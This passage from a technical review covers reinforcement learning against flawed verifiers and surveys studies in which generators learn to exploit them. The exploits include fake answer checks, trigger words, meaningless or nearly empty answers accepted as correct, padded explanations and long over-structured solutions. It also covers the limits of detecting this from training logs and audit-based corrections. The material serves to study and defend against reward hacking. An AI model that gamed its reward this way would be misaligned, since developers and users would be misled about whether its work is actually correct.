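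A verifier's errors can also cluster within a group of solutions to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight solutions, though the solutions' shared difficulty may explain part of it.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Some generators tolerate more random noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH problems, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent. At that level TPR − FPR is still 0.4, and the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

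The results for Qwen models may be weak evidence of how accurate a verifier needs to be. Gupta and Joshi also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on MATH from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

Accuracy fell further in other experiments. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts in programming tasks. Reversing every verdict in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and without GRPO's usual cap on each update. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points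 in a short test, so their setup may explain some of the loss. Because the length of training was fixed, errors that only slowed learning would also have lowered final accuracy.

Researchers disagree about which kind of verifier error does more harm. Rad and colleagues compared verifiers with the same true positive rate minus false positive rate (TPR − FPR) of 0.3. According to Gupta and Joshi, the generator scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false rejections more harmful on GSM8K. Practical advice also conflicts, with Plesner and colleagues recommending prioritising precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and Rad and colleagues recommending maximising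 TPR − FPR.

The generator's success rate may explain part of this. Take a lenient verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and a strict one that accepts 40 and 10 per cent. TPR − FPR is 0.3 for both. By the signal-strength formula, the strict verifier's signal is about 29 per cent stronger when the generator solves 20 per cent of problems, and almost 60 per cent stronger when it solves 2 per cent. When the generator solves 80 per cent, the lenient verifier's signal is about 29 per cent stronger. Rad and colleagues' generator scored about 20 even with clean rewards, whereas many current models solve most of GSM8K. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. If it is right, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections on hard problems, even when they are random.

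But false rejections also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a generator reached 51.8 per cent with a rule-based checker and 54.5 per cent after the researchers corrected the checker's false rejections. The harm is greatest when a generator rarely succeeds, because each false rejection removes one of its few rewards.

### Errors the generator can learn to repeat

A learned verifier tends to give similar verdicts on similar text, so its mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of solution. Suppose it accepts every wrong solution that ends with a fake check of the answer and rejects all other wrong solutions. If 5 per cent of wrong solutions initially end this way, the false positive rate is 5 per cent, as before. But a wrong solution with a fake check earns 1 every time, while a correct solution earns 0.9 on average. The generator can learn to write fake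 checks, and as it does, the false positive rate on its solutions climbs towards 100 per cent. The formula for expected reward still holds at each moment, but the reward can now rise because the false positive rate rises, even if s does not.

Egashira and colleagues tested how a checker's errors affect training on arithmetic tasks, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. With a sound checker, the generator reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When it also accepted wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The generator didn't exploit a trigger that got wrong responses accepted only half the time, because using it brought too little extra reward.

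That last result may not carry over to hard problems. A trigger that works half the time offers no advantage to a generator that usually earns the reward by solving the problem. But if the average reward is 0.067, as in the 2 per cent example, the same trigger earns more than seven times the average. Training on hard problems could therefore reinforce even quite unreliable triggers.

Some naturally occurring verifier errors do not grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on programming problems with tests that were too weak. They report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat in two model families and drifted down in the third. Even so, close to half of the reward that the stronger tests would have withheld went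 to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. The weak tests still separated correct programs from incorrect ones on average, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training does not amplify errors under that condition.

### Which verifier errors did most harm

To compare different kinds of error, Arunkumar and colleagues used a task whose reward can be computed exactly. The generator had to explain decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the type of tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of these features, so a program can work out exactly which ones settle each decision. The exact verifier scored how well the features the generator cited matched the ones that mattered. Missing a relevant feature and citing an irrelevant one both lowered the score.

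The team then built seven degraded verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against each for 150 updates. The generator's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives its true score afterwards, with two figures where they repeated the run.

| Verifier | Its fault | Final true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
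| Language-model judge | Another model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5 per cent | Misreads each feature at random | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15 per cent | Same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30 per cent | Same | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

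The sufficiency verifier had an obvious loophole, since citing nearly every feature always settles the decision, and the generator exploited it. In one run, the average number of features it cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6, while under the exact verifier it fell to about 4. The generator also padded its explanations under the recall-only verifier. Under the outcome-only verifier, it almost always got the decision right, so the explanations in a group usually all earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 updates gave no training signal.

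The stale policy and the coarse categories did little harm, as expected under GRPO, because they mostly changed the size of the scores and not their order. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured ordering errors as the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. This was 50 per cent for the outcome-only verifier, 21 per cent for sufficiency and 3 per cent for coarse categories.

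Heavy random noise did about as much damage as overrating, although the paper's title suggests that overrating is the most harmful error. At 15 per cent noise per feature, the verifier misreads at least one feature in about 80 per cent of explanations. The scores also fell below the starting point, whereas the simple theory predicts only slow learning. The theory doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes right-or-wrong rewards and these were graded. In an earlier version of the training setup, without a limit on the size of each update, the 15 per cent run collapsed to 0.083.

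Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much harm as verifiers that underrated them, after adjusting for how often each reward produced an update. They fitted this relationship to 13 runs after seeing the results. In a replication with different software, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval was wide, from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, but the drops were smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the team couldn't explain why.

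Overrating is also harder to notice than noise. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier scored the trained generator at 0.940, when its true score was 0.667. The noisy verifiers' scores fell along with the true ones, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. The judge result is encouraging but comes from a single run, and all of these experiments used small models on one narrow kind of task.

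### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when repeatable errors make a generator worse. They treat training as gradient flow, meaning that the generator's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The verifier stays fixed, gives rewards of 0 or 1, and never rejects a correct solution. Let p be the probability that it accepts a solution, and q the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. The generator's accuracy is then p(1 − q), and it falls while reward rises exactly when

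$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted solutions are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 per cent of solutions and 40 per cent of those are wrong, so accuracy is 30 per cent. If the acceptance rate rises by one percentage point and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises by two, accuracy falls to about 29.6 per cent even though the reward goes up.

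Whether the wrong share grows depends on how the generator's parameters connect different kinds of solution. Write G for correct solutions, H for accepted errors and N for rejected solutions, and let each s̄ be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The wrong share grows if and only if

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

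The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that make correct solutions more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct solutions. This could happen with a verifier that rewards confident, well-organised writing, if the errors it accepts are even more polished than the correct solutions.

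In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, the generator has one response of each kind and an adjustable score for each, and the wrong share grows whenever accepted errors outnumber correct solutions. On the 60 per cent problem, correct solutions outnumber accepted errors by 30 to 1, so the wrong share shrinks, but on the 2 per cent problem accepted errors are more common from the start, so it grows. Solving the example's equations from 2 per cent correct solutions and 4.9 per cent accepted errors gives an accuracy that rises to about 7.5 per cent and then falls towards zero, while acceptance approaches 100 per cent. Early improvement would therefore not guarantee a good result. Moya and colleagues warn that not every neural network behaves like this example.

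They found similar patterns in simulations of contextual bandits, in which a policy makes one choice per prompt. The simulations used eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, and the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When 10 per cent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy improved throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning. A small neural network gave the same three results. The starting share of errors among accepted responses didn't determine the outcome alone, since changing only the features of the rejected responses could prevent the decline at 30 per cent.

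### What training feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't be guaranteed to catch this problem from the training logs if the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. They compare two hypothetical cases with the same verifier and the same generator. In one, every accepted solution is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training never uses the true labels, so it produces the same solutions, rewards and updates in both cases, and any alarm computed from those records goes off equally often.

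The same argument limits attempts to fix the problem during training. If the correct solutions and the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts swap labels, the records stay the same, and so does any adjustment based on them. An adjustment that reduced errors before the swap would therefore reduce correct solutions after it. Penalties for drifting from an earlier copy of the generator have this problem too, because they limit how far the generator moves without distinguishing movement toward correct solutions from movement toward errors. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors, so a monitor that uses some knowledge of the subject can still do well.

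### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted solutions for true correctness. Their method uses the audits to estimate the direction of parameter change that makes accepted errors more likely, then subtracts it from the update. This could also suppress correct solutions that share features with the errors, so the method first removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Since accepted solutions are either correct or wrong, any probability the correction takes from errors must then go to correct solutions. The guarantee requires the audits to cover the errors that actually occur and the correction to outweigh the verifier's reinforcement of those errors.

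The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, using a task that replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair but at least one mistake earlier, so copying the hint earned the full reward for a wrong answer. The researchers had already trained the model on examples of copying, along with correct and rejected answers. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a generator already copies hints, but not whether it would learn to copy them on its own.

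Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 69.5 per cent of answers and 30.5 per cent were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, it accepted 99.4 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2 per cent instead. Auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2 per cent and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Subtracting the estimated error direction without the extra step that protects acceptance worked as well by the end (98.4 per cent with full auditing), though accuracy rose more slowly at first.

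This task used only 72 audits, but it had one planted error and a program that could label every answer perfectly. On hard problems without known answers, somebody has to judge the audited solutions, and the guarantee doesn't cover systematic mistakes in those judgments. An auditor who is fooled by the same bad arguments as the verifier would leave the resulting errors in place.

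## How generators learn to exploit a verifier

When a generator is trained against a flawed verifier, reward and accuracy often rise together at first, because the solutions the verifier accepts are mostly better than the ones it rejects. Then the generator happens to produce something that the verifier wrongly accepts. The training update makes that kind of output more likely, so it earns more reward. Eventually accuracy stalls or falls while reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, although it can happen without any intent to deceive.

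The generator writes so many solutions during training that even very rare outputs appear. In the main experiments by Huang and colleagues, it wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, or about 3.7 million solutions in 450 iterations. An output that occurs once in 100,000 solutions would appear about 37 times, even if training did not make it more likely.

Once the verifier starts rewarding such an output, the output can spread unnoticed for a long time. Suppose each iteration raises its odds by 10 per cent. Starting from one in 100,000 solutions, the output takes about 73 iterations to reach 1 per cent of solutions, but only another 48 to reach half of them. A chart of the average reward would look almost flat for the first 73 iterations and then rise suddenly.

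### How quality changes with optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. They studied reward models that predict which of two responses people would prefer. Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the large model's preferences, optimised generators against the proxies, and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

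They measured how far each generator had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true quality R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β are different for the two methods. Roughly, α determines how much quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. In best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at

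$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the whole gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score, meanwhile, keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results. Making the generator larger made little difference to over-optimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between its proxy score and its true score was about the same. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slowed that movement but didn't improve true quality at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

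Gao and colleagues' explanation for the decline in true quality fits the difference between random and repeatable verifier errors. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a higher score then raises true quality by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score. Since this kind of noise never makes quality fall, they attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

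The reinforcement-learning curve also fits some methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fit how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses, with half the error of a quadratic curve. But both studies measured quality by a model's preferences. In mathematics, a solution that looks good can still be wrong, so the same curves may not apply.

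### A verifier that was shown the answer

Huang and colleagues gave their verifier a task that seems much harder to get wrong, which was to judge whether the generator's final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer. Hand-written rules checked each answer first. Any answer they accepted counted as correct, and a small language model judged the rest.

Training with the rules alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0 per cent. Adding an off-the-shelf reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, raised it to 57.3 per cent. Training with the added model took about a quarter longer, but more training with the rules alone did not reach the same accuracy.

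The team then tried to improve the small model. They sampled its judgments of answers to 1,000 problems, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 examples. On a fixed test set of answers that the rules hadn't accepted, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62. A developer looking only at these figures would have chosen the fine-tuned version.

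The fine-tuned version failed as a reward, however. The team used GPT-4o as a reference judge, meaning a more trusted judge that measures quality but plays no part in training. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the generator's answers to 1,000 training problems. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores. Then the training reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The generator had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long strings of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

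The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6 per cent, barely better than the rules alone, and that figure does not reflect the collapse. The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, its reward diverged from the reference judge's at about iteration 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5 per cent, compared with 58.7 for the rules. On a general science dataset, the rewards diverged after about 200 iterations. The generator scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, down from 36.4 per cent before training.

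This verifier accepted nonsense even though it had the correct answer to compare it with. A reference-free verifier on a hard problem has a harder task, because it must find the flaw in a long argument without a correct answer to compare against. It also reads the whole solution instead of just the final answer, so the generator has more text to vary. The exploits would probably be different, because a verifier that checks the reasoning may reject meaningless text but accept a polished argument with a false step.

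Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they are accurate and complete, and otherwise applying rules first and then using a model to check the answers the rules reject. This order prevents the model from rejecting correct answers that the rules recognise, but the model can still accept wrong answers that the rules reject. The verifier that failed was already part of such a system. Rules also need a known answer to match, so this approach can't be used for the hard problems in the easy-to-hard scheme.

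### Whether discriminative verifiers are safer

The team also recommends preferring discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without written reasoning. To test how easily verifiers could be fooled, they submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer to each verifier, using 471 problems. The table shows how often four verifiers accepted these answers, and the generator's accuracy after training with each verifier. All figures are percentages. The accuracy columns give the average on the mathematics benchmarks after training on each of two mathematics datasets, and the GPQA-Diamond score after training on the science dataset.

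| Model added to the rules | Accepted, all 13 kinds | Accepted, meaningless text | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Off-the-shelf, generative | 12.3 | 20.8 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned by the team, generative | 18.8 | 10.6 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-verifier, generative | 7.7 | 18.1 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| xVerify-3B, discriminative | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

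The discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, was almost impossible to fool in this test. The team then used it to train a generator on DeepScaleR. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's at the reported checkpoints, up to iteration 550. The generator's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 questions, rose to 21.7 per cent. The best result with any other verifier on DeepScaleR was 20.4 per cent.

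Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, a generative verifier writes its reasoning before its verdict, so a misleading answer can influence that reasoning. Second, training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text, whereas a model trained to write explanations may pick up accidental patterns.

Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments provide only weak support for them. The team trained generators against four learned verifiers, and only one was discriminative. That verifier had twice as many parameters as the one that failed, and a different team had trained it on different data, so any of these differences could explain its success. General-verifier is generative and fine-tuned, like the verifier that failed, and has the same number of parameters. But it improved on the rules in all three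 datasets, with no sign of reward hacking, so a verifier doesn't fail just because it writes out its reasoning.

The results of the 13-pattern test don't match the training results very well either. Meaningless text was one of the two main exploits the generator found against the fine-tuned verifier. Yet the off-the-shelf model accepted such text about twice as often as the fine-tuned verifier did, general-verifier accepted it almost as often as the off-the-shelf model, and neither led to reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that their generator wasn't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger generator might succeed, and a training run without reward hacking shows only that a particular generator didn't find an exploit in the time it had.

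Discriminative verifiers can also be exploited. Gao and colleagues' reward models output a single number without written reasoning, and generators still over-optimised them. Discriminative verifiers also have a disadvantage in easy-to-hard training, since Zhang and colleagues found that generative ones transferred better to harder problems.

### Step scores and polished wrong solutions

*VeriGate* provides a closer test, because it used a discriminative verifier that didn't see the answer. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. In one method, the only reward was the product of the step scores. On problems that the generator had failed on every attempt, this reward rose quickly while the share of correct solutions stayed close to zero.

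After training, the verifier used in training gave the generator's solutions an average score of 0.51, while Math-Shepherd, a separate process reward model, gave them 0.03. Only 1.7 per cent of the solutions were correct. The generator had therefore learned to exploit one particular verifier, and using a discriminative verifier had not prevented this.

The researchers compared wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly with wrong solutions that it scored poorly. The high-scoring ones were generally longer, had more steps, and repeated certain stylistic and structural words that had little to do with the mathematics. The researchers conclude that the verifier can overrate long, highly structured solutions.

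The greater number of steps is surprising because multiplying step scores usually lowers the scores of long solutions. A ten-step solution needs a typical score of about 0.93 per step to reach a product of 0.51. Perhaps the generator learned to write many small steps that are hard to fault individually, such as restating the question or defining a symbol. A few such steps would barely lower the score and might make the whole solution look more careful.

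The verifier's scores were also less reliable on harder problems. They separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH, less well on OlympiadBench, and worst on DAPO-MATH-17k, another difficult collection, where many correct solutions received low scores. The verifier's training wasn't limited to easy problems, so this isn't a direct test of easy-to-hard transfer, but this kind of drop in reliability would make a verifier trained on easy problems fail as a reward on harder ones.

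When the team trained the generator on the whole MATH training set, it did much worse with the product of step scores as the reward than with rewards for correct final answers. It scored 14.2 per cent rather than 39.8 per cent on the 500 MATH test problems, and 31.2 per cent rather than 71.1 per cent on GSM8K. For a 7-billion-parameter generator, the gap on MATH was much smaller, at 61.0 per cent with the product and 61.7 per cent with rewards for correct final answers. However, the team updated only a small set of added parameters in that model, which may have limited how far it could learn to exploit the verifier.

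Their remedy is to use the step scores only when known answers provide no guidance. For each problem, the generator writes eight solutions, and a program checks their final answers:

- If some are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the process reward model.
- If all are wrong, training uses the step scores.
- If all are right, the step scores stay off, because the generator has already solved the problem.

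When the method uses step scores, it adds each step's score to those of all later steps, rather than multiplying them, and compares these sums across the group. This is much like GRPO with a process reward model. The small generator scored 41.6 per cent on MATH with this method, slightly more than with known answers alone.

Two comparisons help separate the effects of the gate and the new way of assigning credit. Adding the gate to the product of step scores raised the MATH score from 14.2 to 39.6 per cent, so access to known answers prevented nearly all the damage. The new way of assigning credit without the gate scored 34.0 per cent, which avoided most of the damage, but training on known answers still worked better. The version without the gate is the most relevant to the easy-to-hard scheme because it needs no answers.

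The team also prove that their method's updates stay the same if a change in the generator's style raises or rescales all the sums for a problem in the same way. This protection doesn't extend to uniform errors in the individual step scores. If the verifier scores every step 0.1 too high, the first step of a 20-step solution gains 2 points, while the first step of a five-step solution gains only 0.5. A generator could therefore still earn more by adding steps, which was one of the traits of the overrated solutions. The proof also doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some of the solutions to a problem, as exploits normally do at first.

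The gate needs known answers, because it can't otherwise detect that every solution in a group is wrong. Even with known answers, it offers the least protection on the hardest problems. If a generator solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, all eight solutions in a group will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time, and the learned step scores will then determine the update.

One result favours using step scores despite the exploitation. The team trained the small generator on just the 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed completely. It then scored 36.4 per cent on the MATH test when the reward was the product of step scores, and 20.0 per cent when the reward was based on known answers. On OlympiadBench, the scores were 15.7 and 7.3 per cent. The flawed reward therefore led to a better generator than the correct one, which the generator almost never received. But 36.4 per cent is below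 the 39.8 per cent from training on the full set with known answers. Without the generator's scores before training, we also cannot tell whether the step scores improved it or just did less harm than the known answers.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

Outside mathematics, a response can be partly right, and developers often use rubrics as rewards. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming a particular side effect or advising the patient to see a doctor. A verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The rubric gives the verifier more help than a reference-free verifier gets in mathematics, but less than a complete answer would.

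*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both were general-purpose models following a prompt. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority verdict of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

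To measure how much of the generator's apparent progress was false, the team compared checkpoints 25 iterations apart on 300 test questions in each subject. They defined the exploitation rate at checkpoint t as

$$\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N_t is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J_t is 1 if all three reference judges say the response fails the criterion. For example, if the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the judges all reject only the one with weight 5, the exploitation rate is 50 per cent.

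| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | rose from 39 to 65 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63 to 75 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Training against the weak verifier produced real gains at first. In medicine, the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 iterations, then stalled and had slipped to 0.36 by iteration 450, while the training reward kept rising. The exploitation rate started at about 39 per cent for both the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter generators and rose by a similar amount in each. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger generators over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

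The exploitation rate can be above zero even if a generator has learned nothing. Its responses vary, so some criteria will count as newly credited, and a weak verifier will wrongly credit some of them. The rate can also rise because real improvements have run out, leaving a larger share of errors among the new credits. The decline on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that uses criteria written by doctors, is therefore important evidence. The generator trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by iteration 200 and then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores imply about a fifth. With the strong verifier, the generator reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

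The weak verifier made several kinds of mistake, not just one that the generator could trigger with a single trick. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier was wrong in each of 53,447 cases from all four runs, then grouped the descriptions. In 36 per cent of cases, the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it credited a claim or explanation that the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. These shares hardly changed during training or between verifiers, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors. Exploitation can therefore be a gradual increase in ordinary mistakes, which would be harder to spot than the nonsense in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

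Some of the strong verifier's remaining errors may actually be errors by the reference judges. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the three judges' unanimous verdicts did. Their macro-F1 scores, which average performance on passed and failed criteria, were all between 80 and 81. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two verifiers were therefore four to six points apart on a fixed test, but the difference between them was much larger in training.

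### What stronger verification did not remove

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the reference judges to compare the generator's responses from before and after training with the strong verifier in medicine. The judges preferred the trained generator on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original generator on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them.

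After training, the generator's responses were almost three times as long. On a seven-point scale, their completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help to explain this, since about 90 per cent of their weight was for including something and only about 9 per cent for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the responses met more of the criteria for including something (up from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent) and slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (down from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent).

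A stronger verifier still reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. The size of the decline also depended on the questions. When the team repeated the medical comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

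The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the original generator. The judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of response that the rubrics encouraged. The team also ran each training configuration only once and did not test whether changing the rubrics would solve the problem. They suggest giving more weight to criteria that penalise errors, or updating the rubrics during training as new faults appear.

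## Retraining the verifier as the generator improves

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues, the verifiers stayed fixed while the generators changed, and the generators learned to exploit them. An obvious remedy is to keep training the verifier on the generator's new solutions. Those solutions need labels, and attempts at retraining differ mainly in where the labels come from.

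### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

A fixed verifier can become less reliable even if the generator never finds a trick that fools it. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 wrong solutions, 900 with obvious flaws and 100 with subtle ones. The verifier catches 95 per cent of the obvious flaws and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. It therefore accepts 45 solutions with obvious flaws and 90 with subtle ones, a false positive rate of 13.5 per cent.

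Training the generator mostly removes the flaws that the verifier can detect. If obvious flaws become ten times rarer and subtle ones stay as common, the generator writes only 190 wrong solutions, but the verifier accepts about 95 of them, so its false positive rate rises to 50 per cent. The rate rises even though the verifier's weights haven't changed, because most of the remaining mistakes are ones it was always bad at detecting. Retraining the verifier to detect them requires correctly labelled examples of subtle flaws, and those labels are the hardest to get.

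### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alternates between training a verifier and training a generator. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the system in November 2025. The generator writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the verifier judges them without a reference proof.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, prioritizing olympiads and problems from after 2010. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the first proofs. These tended to be short and full of errors, so the team had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

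The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis that lists a proof's faults and ends with a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, its reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives a score of 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 receives half the reward.

Like the reward that Yang and colleagues first used for their proof verifier, this one checks the verdict but not the analysis behind it. Suppose experts give a proof 0.5 because it omits a minor case. A verifier that misses the omission, reports a nonexistent arithmetic error and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. The invented error would mislead a generator trying to revise its proof and corrupt any labels based on the verifier's analyses.

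Shao and colleagues' answer is meta-verification, a second judgment that checks whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then resumed training the verifier with the meta-verifier's rating as an extra factor in the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

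R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s|. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, and its ratings had also been part of the reward, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but that are no better at finding faults.

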